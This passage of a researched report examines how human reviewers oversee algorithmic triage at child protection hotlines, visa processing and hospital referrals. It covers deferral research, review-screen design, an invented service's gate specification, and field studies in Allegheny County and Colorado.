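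The cost rule is a special case of this theorem. If the loss is in euros and the system would close every unread contact, the expected advantage is *p* × *r* × *M*. If a miss costs 5,000 euros and there are no false alarms, the advantage is 22.50 euros for an average low-band contact, 135 in the middle band and 810 in the high band. The invented service has enough staff to read only 40% of its contacts, so its threshold is somewhere between 22.50 and 135 euros, rather than the 6 euros a review costs.

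Okati and colleagues also show that a model trained to handle every case is often not the best one for sharing work with people. Developers can instead train it to do well on the cases it will keep. In a simulation, the average loss was 0.0053 when the model decided everything and 0.0020 when people took the cases that the policy chose. It fell to 0.0009 when the researchers also retrained the model for its own share, but rose to 0.0031 when they combined the retrained model with the old model's routing policy. A service that trains its model this way depends heavily on its reviewers, because when none are on duty, the model has to decide the cases it was not trained to handle well.

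### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

The theorem assumes that either the person or the model decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this wastes information. Two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. The model has one fact and the person has the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two options, and no way of dividing the cases between them gives more than 50% accuracy. If the person gives the model the missing fact, it can answer correctly every time.

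Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best policy for asking also has a threshold. The policy compares the model's expected loss with and without the person's information. A hotline could have someone ring the caller back to ask one question, such as the child's age, and the software could then score the report again. This may take less time than a full review, but it isn't a gate, because the software still decides. The advantage shrinks if the reviewer can see everything the software sees, since she can then combine it with the new information herself.

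### When confidence is a reliable guide

Many services have no estimate of their reviewers' errors, so they defer the cases on which the system has low confidence. Doku gives a condition under which raising the confidence threshold never makes the automated decisions less accurate. At every threshold, the system must be at least as accurate on the cases above it as on the cases in any range just below it. A service can check this by sorting past cases into ranges of confidence and comparing the accuracy in each.

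Doku ran this check on 10,000 hospital stays that software had assigned to 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily across five confidence ranges, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Confidence was therefore a valid guide to accuracy, but the software was too weak for this to save much work. At a threshold that gave 93% accuracy, the software could route only 3% of the stays, leaving people to handle the other 97%.

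The condition can fail when circumstances have changed since training. In another of Doku's tests, a model learned from older film ratings and then predicted newer ones, with confidence measured by the number of past ratings for the viewer and the film. Setting aside the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside 25% increased it to 1.035. The number of past ratings did not show whether tastes had changed. Disagreement among five versions of the model was a better signal, and setting aside the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

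The work is a single author's preprint about film ratings, which are very different from triage, but a child protection model could plausibly fail in the same way. A family may have a long, uneventful record, and a violent partner may have moved in last week. The model would have plenty of data on the family, but the important fact, the partner's arrival, would be missing from it.

A confidence threshold can't catch the errors that a system makes with high confidence. Suppose ten of the 30 urgent contacts in the invented service's low band involve a symptom absent from the training data, and the system gives each of them a 0.1% chance of being urgent. If the service hires more reviewers and they work down the list by score, they will reach those ten last. Recalibrating the scores won't help much either if the system can't distinguish the ten from thousands of harmless contacts. To find them,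 the service needs the separate triggers for unfamiliar cases, or a random sample of closed contacts. Routing by confidence can also send reviewers a larger share of some groups' cases, as in the consumer credit example.

### Caps and absent reviewers

A cap on human work has to hold on busy days as well as on average. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, tested a system that screens eye photographs for glaucoma and can refer any photograph to one of 12 human readers. The system compares the software's expected loss from errors with the reader's expected loss plus a penalty for using the reader's time. It also accounts for which readers are available and limits the total share of photographs referred.

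On 899 test images, the system deferred 43.7%, and accuracy rose from 75.5% for the software alone to 96.0%. But the combined system missed 11.3% of the patients with glaucoma, up from 6.8% for the software alone. The improvement came from patients without glaucoma, among whom false alarms fell from 27.5% to 2.7%. Zhan's cost measure counted a miss as worse than a false alarm, but the total cost still fell by more than 80% because false alarms fell so much. The designers of an emergency line might reject that trade, so they should look at misses separately from overall accuracy or cost. The test was retrospective, and Zhan had to infer some of the readers' judgments.

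Most of the benefit came from a fairly small amount of human work. Accuracy averaged 89.7% when the system could defer up to 25% of the images to a person, and 94.2% when it could defer up to 40%. Raising the limit to 70% added only half a percentage point, and the system then deferred just 48% of the images.

However, the demand for readers varied widely. The system deferred 24.5% of the test images from the collection Zhan had used to train the software, but 79.8% of those from another collection, where the software alone was right only 49% of the time. A service staffed for the overall average could face nearly twice the expected work when unfamiliar cases arrive. Zhan's system keeps the software's answer when no reader is available. At a gate, the case would have to wait, so a designer should decide in advance which cases can wait and for how long.

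### Human accuracy from old records

To use the theorem, a service has to estimate how often its reviewers would be wrong on each kind of case. When it routes a case, it knows neither the correct answer nor what the reviewer would say. Okati and colleagues therefore trained another model to approximate the best policy from past cases with known answers. They tested it on tweets and galaxy images, where the majority human label also counted as the correct answer, which probably makes people look more accurate than they are. A first-contact service has a harder problem, because it often learns the outcome only for cases that someone investigated.

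These estimates also go out of date as experienced staff leave or guidelines change. Suppose the person's chance of error on case C has risen from 10% to 35%, but the routing policy still uses the old figure. The service keeps deferring C and D, and its expected errors rise from 0.75 to 1.00. With the new figure, it would defer D and E instead and have 0.88 expected errors.

Predictions of the model's own errors can deteriorate too. In Doku's film tests, a classifier learned to pick out predictions with unusually large errors. Given one such prediction and one ordinary one, it ranked them correctly about 71% of the time on the training data but only about 61% to 62% of the time on new data. Chance would give 50%. A weakened predictor may still be of some use. On the newer ratings, setting aside the 25% of predictions with the highest predicted error reduced the typical error from 1.027 to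 1.016.

Collecting fresh estimates takes expert time, since several people may have to judge the same past cases. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this time by consulting at most one expert on each training case. Their method picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask for an answer when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. They report the same accuracy as the standard approach with less than 40% of the queries. The method saves expert time only while the system is being built, and it assumes that developers already know the right answer to every training case.

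### How the mix of cases affects the reviewer

Even a correct, recent estimate of reviewers' accuracy can become wrong once the system starts routing cases, because deferral changes which cases they see. A nurse who used to take every call may now get only the ones that are difficult for the software, and her accuracy across all calls may not carry over to these.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first examined how far deferral changes the mix of cases reviewers see. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. A hospital would probably want this, but it means reviewers no longer see the ordinary caseload.

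They then tested the effect in an online experiment in which 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without learning whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up half of the images in one group, 90% in another and 10% in the third. Participants were less accurate on whichever type was more common in their queue. For smooth galaxies, accuracy was 62% when they made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 79% when they made up 10%. Overall accuracy was also lower in the two unbalanced groups, at about 65% compared with 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

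Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix, though they treat this explanation as exploratory. Students in a multiple-choice exam sometimes doubt themselves and switch after a long run of one answer, and something similar may have happened here. In the unbalanced groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong than those who changed after a short one.

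Earlier research found that people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a breast scan, miss it more often than they would if it were common. This prevalence effect usually appears when at most 10% of the items contain the target. In a queue of mostly non-urgent contacts, it would lead reviewers to overlook urgent ones, whereas the pattern in the galaxy experiment would lead them to escalate contacts that aren't urgent. The experiment can't show which effect would prevail among nurses or caseworkers, who have training and know that a miss can be serious.

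The invented service would face this problem if it found the staff to read its low band, where only one contact in 200 is urgent. The assumption that reviewers recognise 90% of urgent contacts may well be wrong there, even if it holds in the high band. If they recognised only 60%, the reviews would be worth their cost only if a miss cost more than 2,000 euros, not counting the cost of false alarms. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they didn't test whether this helps. The service would also need to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the queue they read, because a figure from a training exercise with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent calls could be far too high.

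## Designing the human step at first contact

After a service chooses which contacts its reviewers read, it must decide what each reviewer sees, in what order, and what actions she can take. These decisions, many of which look like screen layout and office routine, largely determine whether the reviewer forms her own view of the case or only approves a score.

### What the reviewer sees

A system can offer advice, such as a score beside the file, or it can pre-select a decision that the reviewer confirms or changes. A default saves time on obvious cases and lets managers count every disagreement. With advice alone, a manager can't tell whether a reviewer who closed a contact scored 14 out of 20 was disagreeing with the system. But a default also discourages disagreement, because a reviewer can accept it with one click but must justify changing it. According to a research summary published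 by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in April 2024, some of the county's hotline screeners told researchers that they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with the score. Defaults are therefore safest where wrongly accepting one does little harm, which usually means a default to escalate.

A reviewer who sees the score before reading a file can spend longer on files with high scores, but she may then look for evidence that supports the score. If she records her own view first, the score cannot influence it. Allegheny County chose this order when it introduced its tool in 2016. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, describes how screeners rated the risk and safety of each case themselves, and how the software locked those ratings once they had viewed the score.

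One screener wanted the ratings unlocked so that staff could adjust them later. Staff could then change their ratings to match the score, and the county would lose its record of what they had thought without it. It would be better to keep the first rating locked and add a second box for a revised one. But a reviewer who rates first may ignore the score once she has committed herself. Three screeners who did not use the score said they had formed their recommendation before running it.

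Reviewers can also guess a contact's score from its place in the queue. If the invented service puts high-band contacts first, as it should when short delays matter, a reviewer working at the top of the queue knows roughly how the system rated those contacts.

A number shows differences within a band, but it may suggest more precision than the model has, and few reviewers could say how a 17 differs from an 18. A band is quicker to read, and the service can print its meaning beside it, such as "about 18 in 100 contacts in this band are urgent". Either can hide how the system arrived at its result. In the first version of Allegheny's tool, screeners saw one number, the highest across all the children in a report and across two models. One model predicted removal from home and the other predicted a further report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*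 (2019) gives the example of an older child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for a further report, and a younger one who scored 7 and 11. The screener saw only the 15 and could not tell from it which child or outcome it referred to. The county later dropped the further-report model because a high score on it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

If the score only determines who reads the file, the reviewer may not need to see the score, but she does need the records. Allegheny's screeners reported that the county's data warehouse contained outdated details, such as the address of a family that had moved. The tool drew on the same warehouse, so a screener who could compare the records with the caller's account had a chance of spotting a score built on bad data. But searching the records usually took 10 to 15 minutes, and sometimes an hour or more.

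A score can also discourage screeners from searching the records. When Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 screeners, a little over 60% said they rarely or never searched the records again after a high score. Most explained that they had already searched, which is reasonable, but one said that "the score stands for what is pulled". A designer can reduce this risk by showing the caller's own words first in every file, keeping the full records one click away, and not replacing either with a summary.

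### What the reviewer can do

The person who speaks to the caller is often not authorized to override the system. In Allegheny's 2016 design, the screener made a recommendation and a supervisor approved or changed it. The supervisor could learn what the screener had noticed in the caller's voice only from a written note or a short conversation, which might leave some of it out.

Requiring approval gives the service a second chance to catch mistakes, but it takes reviewers' time. Suppose the invented service had a second reader check every closure in the high band. If reviewers misjudge one in ten contacts of each kind, they close 738 non-urgent contacts and 18 urgent ones a month. Rereading all 756 would take about 76 hours and, if the second reader were as accurate as the first, would catch about 16 of the 18. That is one urgent contact for every 4.7 hours, compared with 3.7 hours for first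 readings in the middle band and 22 in the low band. Second readings should therefore come after first readings in the middle band and before those in the low band. They would probably catch fewer mistakes than calculated here, because whatever misled the first reader is still in the file.

Allowing overrides in only one direction takes less work. In California's version of Structured Decision Making, a worker who disagrees with a family's risk score may raise the risk level but not lower it. Such a rule guards against under-triage but leads to more over-triage.

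The effort each option takes can influence reviewers, even when nobody intends it to. If closing takes one click and escalating takes a form, tired reviewers will probably close more cases. A designer can reverse this, within limits, by making closing take more work than escalating. If reviewers misjudge one in ten, they close 2,628 of the 3,000 middle-band contacts each month. Adding two minutes to each closure would take 88 hours a month, enough to read 876 other contacts, of which about 26 would be urgent at the middle band's rate. Choosing from a short list would add only 15 seconds per closure, or 11 hours a month. Justified closures would also take the extra work, so if there is too much of it, reviewers may send someone to a family's door mainly to avoid it.

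Recorded reasons help the next member of staff, the manager who checks the work and anyone who wants to contest the decision. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing with the system takes less effort, so every decision should have a reason, however short. A standard phrase, like those in Canada's generic visa refusals, is of little use. A supervisor can check a specific reason, such as "The baby is feeding normally and the mother will ring again at six", and the mother can dispute it.

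None of this helps if the reviewer has no time to read. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners took an average of 25 to 35 minutes to gather the information on a report and write it up. At the county's more recent rate of over 80 decisions a day, that pace would take at least 33 staff hours daily. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal government figures that suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If she is right, an officer would barely have time to open an employer's letter and a bank statement, let alone weigh them. A service should time real reviews, including the searches, before it sets a target. If it then lacks the staff hours, it should review fewer cases rather than shorten every review.

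A caller who thinks the system has misjudged her should be able to reach a person without having to prove it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts employment insurance claims describes a simple way to do this. When a client asks about her file, an officer recalculates the claim, so she doesn't need to know that software sorted it. Staff also spot-check random claims for which the system predicts no change in benefits.

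Letting callers ask for a person favours those who are confident enough to ask, and reviewing their contacts takes time. If 5% of the invented service's 6,000 low-band callers asked, the reviews would take 30 hours a month. Mentioning the option in every reply, in the language of the original message, would make it somewhat fairer.

Whether later staff should see the score depends on their job. A nurse deciding whom to ring first may need it. An investigator determining whether a report is true is better off without it, because a high score might influence her finding, and the service could then no longer use that finding to check the score. She can still see the caller's account and the records.

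### Allegheny County's two protocols

Pennsylvania law lets Allegheny County decide whether to investigate general protective services reports, which made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool gives each of these reports a score from 1 to 20. Under the rules in force in April 2024, a protocol may pre-select the decision for a report near either end of the scale.

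The high-risk protocol covers scores of 18 to 20 if at least one child in the household is under 16, and it pre-selects an investigation. The low-risk protocol covers scores of 1 to 12 if all the children are seven or older, and it pre-selects closure. When a protocol applies, the screener sees its name instead of the score. The households in this table are invented.

| Score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Pre-selected decision |
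|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4 and 17 | High-risk protocol | Investigate |
| 19 | 16 and 17 | 19 | None |
| 15 | 3 | 15 | None |
| 10 | 5 and 12 | 10 | None |
| 10 | 7 and 12 | Low-risk protocol | Close |

If a household includes a five-year-old, its case never defaults to closure, however low the score. That seems sensible, since small children can't call the hotline themselves. Supervisors can override both the default to close and the default to investigate, and the department reports they do so regularly. In the two years to November 2018, staff followed the default to investigate in only 61% of cases.

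The same label can cover every score from 1 to 12, although a supervisor might reasonably look harder at a 12 than at a 1. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Allegheny's score, like the western county's, predicts removal within two years, but one staff member told Hornby Zeller Associates that colleagues normally use the word to mean imminent danger. A report about a ten-year-old in danger tonight could therefore reach the supervisor labelled "low-risk", with closure already selected. This default is the more worrying of the two because nobody visits after a closure.

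Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, because the county wants it to influence only the screening decision, not findings of maltreatment or decisions to remove a child. They do know that a colleague thought the report worth investigating, so they don't start entirely neutral. In 2024, the county planned to give screeners feedback on their overrides and was considering replacing the single score with several scores for different outcomes.

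### Canada's visitor-visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad by complexity. According to Bellissimo Law Group, a Canadian law firm, rules written by experienced officers first pull out complex cases, and a model then sorts the rest into three tiers. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the system can approve eligibility for simple applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The automation is one-sided because the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. IRCC reports that eligibility assessment is 87% faster for simple files.

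The official impact assessment, which Das and colleagues describe in detail, places the system at level II, meaning a moderate and reversible impact, and rates the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as little to none. IRCC bases that rating on the software's role, which is only to sort and approve. Officers may reconsider an automatic approval if they find something that affects it. But they do not know the triage rules and are not told about the system's analysis, which should leave them to judge each application on its contents.

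Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a series of explicit questions, and praised it as simple and transparent. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. However, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that the department keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security. If applicants knew that a particular answer led to quick approval, they might well all give it.

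Das and colleagues argue that the assessment overlooks much of what applicants go through. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer, and it rates the harm as moderate and reversible while taking little account of waiting. One Reddit user needed her parents' help before a birth in November, so reversing a refusal in December would not help her. They also point out that automatic approval mostly speeds up cases that were already easy. Their evidence is thin, though, because only about 160 of the 3,227 posts (5%) concerned visitor visas specifically, and the people who wrote them could not know whether triage, ordinary checks or a backlog had caused a delay.

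Lawyers disagree with IRCC about how well officers are shielded from the system's risk analysis. Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk, but IRCC says they never see such an analysis. She has found risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, which is consistent with IRCC's account but also with officers seeing flags and not recording them. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. IRCC replies that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration, but this doesn't help applicants whose files spend months in the wrong queue.

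The same department made the opposite choice for work permit applications from inside Canada. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes how officers receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application. IRCC presents the result neutrally, trains officers not to be swayed by it, and states in the manual that the categories give no guidance on an applicant's risk. It also monitors whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the tools, but agreement means little if officers can see the tool's output when they decide.

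### Whom to keep in the dark

Allegheny shows the system's recommendation to the person who makes the screening decision and hides it from those who investigate afterwards. In Canada's visa triage, the officer who decides doesn't see the system's analysis, which makes the officer's judgment more independent. This also helps if IRCC retrains the model on officers' decisions, because any decisions copied from the model would train it on its own output.

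An officer can't correct a classification that IRCC hides from her. If the model puts a simple application in the slowest tier, she can approve it only after the applicant has already waited. IRCC can't hide everything, because an application that arrives with its eligibility approved shows the officer what the system concluded. IRCC sends a share of these automatic approvals for full human review, which can reveal approvals that officers would have refused, but not simple applications stuck in a slow tier.

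The better arrangement depends on the harm a warning could prevent. A visa officer reads the application anyway, so a remark that the system found it complex adds little. On an emergency line, a reviewer who is about to close a contact with a high score needs to know the score before the caller hangs up.

### Introducing the system in stages

A review step that seems sound when planned can fail once the service is busy, so it makes sense to introduce it gradually. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes how NHS Lothian, a Scottish health board, did this with the consulting firm Deloitte. Consultant doctors at the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh were reading 30 to 40 gastroenterology referrals a day from family doctors, spending four to five minutes on each. The project team trained a model on 12,000 past referrals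 to predict each one's urgency and the next step, such as an endoscopy.

From January 2019, the model ran in parallel with clinicians, who still made the decisions while the project compared the model's decisions with theirs. In January 2020, the model went live for two low-risk patient groups, and clinicians reviewed each referral after the model had triaged it. The system has since automatically triaged 40% to 50% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer.

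A parallel run shows how often the model and the clinicians differ, but not which of them is right. A check at NHS Lothian had found significant variation in the clinicians' own decisions, so matching them is a modest standard. A parallel run also can't test the human step, because nobody is reviewing the model's decisions yet. The live trial tested the human step on patients for whom a mistake should have mattered least. NHS England reports that the model performed in line with clinicians on the referrals it automated, but gives no error rates. The case study is not independent, since its contacts are the hospital's clinical lead and a manager at Deloitte.

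Canada introduced its visa triage by country, starting with China and India in 2018 because of their high volume. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* dates the extension to all other countries to January 2022. Starting with a large group produces results quickly but exposes more people to early mistakes. Allegheny County had to correct faults after launching its tool in August 2016. Some reports contained duplicate client numbers, which raised doubts about the score, and others lacked the numbers the tool needed to produce one. Running the tool in parallel for a few weeks might have exposed both problems before November, when the county fixed them.

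### A gate specification for the invented service

Suppose the next stage at the invented service is a two-hour visit, and the service can't staff 1,640 hours of needless visits. People would then have to decide the contacts in the high band. The 400 hours must also cover callers who ask for a person, a random check of closed contacts and the compulsory referral of infants.

| Work | Contacts a month | Hours |
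|---|---|---|
| High band | 1,000 | 100 |
| Middle band, highest scores first | 2,400 | 240 |
| Low-band reports about children under one | 300 | 30 |
| Low-band callers who ask for a person | 200 | 20 |
| Random sample of closed contacts | 100 | 10 |
| All | 4,000 | 400 |

This leaves 600 middle-band contacts without a reviewer, so a gate across the whole band would add that many to the backlog every month. Instead, the service raises the cut-off and treats the 600 lowest-scoring contacts as low-band. At the middle band's average rate, 18 of them would be urgent, though probably fewer because their scores are the lowest. Managers should check after a few months whether the infant rule and callers' requests identify at least as many urgent contacts.

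Under the specification, reviewers see a score only when they are about to close a high-band contact. This keeps their first judgment independent and still warns them where a miss is most likely. The service would have to test whether a late warning changes enough minds.

1. No high-band or middle-band contact closes until a reviewer has decided. The same applies to every low-band report about a child under one and to every caller who asks for a person.
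2. The queue shows high-band contacts first. Each file opens on the caller's own words, with the full records one click away and no score.
3. The reviewer chooses to escalate or close, on any relevant ground, including what she learns by ringing back. The software locks this first answer.
4. If she has chosen to close a high-band contact, the screen states that about 18 in 100 contacts in this band are urgent and asks for a final decision.
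5. A reviewer can escalate or close without approval. If she is unsure, she asks the supervisor on shift, and if they disagree, the contact goes forward.
6. For every decision, she selects the deciding fact from a short list or types her own. To close a high-band contact, she also writes one sentence.
7. Reviews take six minutes on average, including the recording, and no reviewer has a personal quota. If the average rises, the manager raises the cut-off for the middle band.
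8. A high-band contact that nobody has opened within 15 minutes goes to the supervisor, as does a middle-band contact after four hours. No contact closes because time has run out.
9. Low-band callers keep the warning signs, the phone number and the two-week window for a second call. Anyone who asks for a person need not give a reason.
10. Visiting staff receive the caller's account, the records and the reviewer's reasons, but not the score.
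11. For the first month, the system scores contacts in the background while staff work as before. It then goes live for one group of callers whose cases staff can easily correct, and reviewers still read every contact in that group that the system would close. The service adds another group only if at most five in 1,000 of those contacts prove urgent.

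## Field tests of override at child protection hotlines

A gate like the invented service's justifies the staff time it takes only if reviewers can tell when a score is misleading and act on that knowledge. Researchers have studied this using real reports in three American counties. Allegheny County accidentally showed its staff wrong scores. A county in Colorado withheld scores for randomly chosen families, and the western county with the screening teams could display scores only in its morning sessions.

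### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch of Allegheny's tool, some of the database queries that fed its model returned zero where the true figure was higher, so a family with several earlier referrals could get the score of a family with none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screeners did not know about the fault, although they could look up the correct figures in the county's records.

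De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed scores blindly. For reports up to December 2017, they compared the score shown to the screener with the score the model would have given with the right data. They excluded reports the county was legally required to investigate and families already under investigation, because staff had no choice about those. This left 11,802 referrals.

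Staff did not simply follow the display. If they had, they would have investigated all cases with similar displayed scores at about the same rate. Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They also investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those with the lowest correct scores.

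Staff also went against wrong scores at the top of the scale, though less often. At that time, a removal score of 18 or more gave a case the label "mandatory screen-in", an early form of the county's high-risk protocol, and only a supervisor could approve closing the case. Staff investigated 66% of all cases shown with the label, but 57% of those shown with it only because of the fault. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the gap between rightly and wrongly labelled cases must have been larger than nine points.

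Below the top band, staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. They investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored cases with a similar displayed score. The hotline was therefore better protected against under-triage than over-triage, at least when the error came from the score. A case with a correct score of 17 has no mandatory label but may still need an investigation, so the 57% is not an error rate.

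Screeners could have produced these results without recognising a mistake in the score. A screener who listens to the caller and reads the records will find more to worry about in a family with a long history, whatever the score. This is partly encouraging for designers, because reviewers need not understand the model to protect people from its errors. But staff who correct for a fault one case at a time may never report it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed the zeros if the display had shown the model's inputs. They add that screeners might equally have trusted such a summary and stopped opening the original records.

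The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 band, the county accepted more than half of the under-scored ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' judgment, but the comparison leaves out cases that were not investigated. The caseworkers who accepted families for services could also read the same family histories as the screeners, so their decisions were not an independent check.

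The researchers' calculation of the correct scores may also be flawed, because they did it later, when some records had changed for ordinary reasons, such as a caseworker identifying a different perpetrator. If investigations tend to add damaging details to a family's record, an investigated family's original score will look too low even if it was right on the day. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have mattered less than the fault, but the changes could still account for part of the difference between 60% and 30%.

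### Allegheny's agreement rates

Published figures for how often Allegheny's staff followed the mandatory label include 61%, 66% and about three quarters. They differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because "mandatory" can refer to the label shown on the screen or to the label that the correct score would have produced.

| Cases counted | Period | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
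| Mandatory on screen, in the county's own figures | Two years to November 2018 | 61% |
| Mandatory on screen, where staff had a choice | August 2016 to December 2017 | 66% |
| Mandatory on screen only because of the fault | August 2016 to December 2017 | 57% |
| Mandatory by the correct score | August 2016 to December 2017 | 71% |
| Would have been mandatory, before the tool existed | January 2015 to July 2016 | 58% |

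The county's 61% covers almost a year more than the 66%, so staff may have overridden the label more often in 2018. The exclusions that De-Arteaga and colleagues made probably don't explain the difference, because the county's figure would have been higher if it had counted reports that the law required it to investigate. The displayed score can also mislead anyone recalculating these rates, because the label depended only on the model that predicted removal, which was one of two in the tool. A case could display a 19 because of a high score for a further report without being mandatory. Agreement rates, including the figure of about three quarters, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which years, which score and which reports they cover.

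The last row matters most for judging the tool's influence. Staff were already investigating 58% of such cases before they had scores, so most of the later agreement would probably have occurred without them. The rate rose by 13 points in the month of the launch, while the share of all reports that the county investigated stayed at around 45%.

The label may not have caused this rise. Among cases that were mandatory by the correct score, staff investigated about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the label had caused the rise, staff should have investigated a smaller share of the cases that lost it through the fault. Perhaps the tool changed how staff read every file, for example by reminding them to take family history seriously. The data can't confirm this, but something similar seems to have happened in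 Colorado.

### Experience and pressure to comply

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that Allegheny's screeners coped well because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this on decisions that 76 screeners made between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, 16 junior screeners had started after it, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The groups handled cases with similar average scores.

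At every displayed score, senior screeners screened in more cases than the others, and the difference remained after Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the allegations, the family's make-up and the supervisor. Less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely, perhaps because they had less knowledge of their own to draw on. The difference may also reflect how cases were assigned, since supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, and the score may not capture that complexity. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children came to harm, so they could not tell which group decided better.

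The study found no evidence that senior screeners compensated for the fault better than junior screeners did. This counts against the idea that only people trained without a score can correct a faulty one, although with 11 senior screeners the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The junior screeners also had senior colleagues to learn from. An agency where everyone started after the launch would have no such colleagues, and no study has followed one long enough to see what happens.

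Some of the agreement may have been reluctant. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny's hotline workers about how they used the score. Pressure from the organisation affected how far workers relied on the score, as did what they knew about a case beyond it, what they believed the tool could do, and their awareness that it predicted something different from what they had to decide.

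Such pressure is easy to understand, since a supervisor who closes a mandatory case has her name on the override and faces blame if closing it proves to be a mistake. Staff still closed about a third of the labelled cases, so they were often able to resist the pressure. Interviews can't establish how many of the rest they would have closed without it.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare staff decisions with the scores. Testing whether children are safer when staff have a score also requires cases that staff decided without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with such cases, covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly chose whether staff would have scores available for each newly reported family. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again.

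Teams of about six people met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read out the caller's account, a team member opened the tool. For families in the treatment group, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, displaying the highest score most prominently. It showed no scores for the other families, and the discussion continued as usual. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they had it. The model was similar to the western county's and also left out the current allegation.

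Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers had not used. They concentrated on the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, to allow time for injuries to appear. Children without scores averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries, and children with scores averaged 0.06 fewer, a 29% reduction. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a reduction of about 6% to one of about 51%.

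Making the score available also reduced the share of children in the worst 1% on a combined index of harm by about two thirds, or some 20 children. Hospital visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change, so the trial provides good evidence of fewer injuries but only indirect evidence of less abuse. To check that families had not just become more wary of hospitals, Grimon and Mills looked at visits for cancer and Covid, which a child protection decision should not affect, and found no difference.

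The researchers had not planned in advance to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year. They disclose the change, and the main results hold when they include everyone. The trial took place during the pandemic in a county that is 92% white and richer than average, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

### How the score helped

Having the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. The county investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and the link between a child's score and the team's decision barely changed. This rules out the simplest explanation, that teams investigated more families or more of those with high scores.

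Children whose reports the teams closed had somewhat less later harm if the team had seen a score, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among children the county investigated, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% of those with scores and 6% of those without. The caseworkers did not routinely see the score, so it probably did not influence what they looked for.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared 4.3 percentage points more often in the notes of discussions with a score. References to siblings or custody rose by 4.1 points, a result that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers chose these word groups based on their theory after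 two standard methods of text analysis had found no pattern, so the evidence from the notes is suggestive at best.

Almost all of the reduction in harm from the score was in complicated cases, those in which the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. This fits the idea that the score helped people think, but it also means an agency can't expect the same benefit if its staff have no time for complicated cases.

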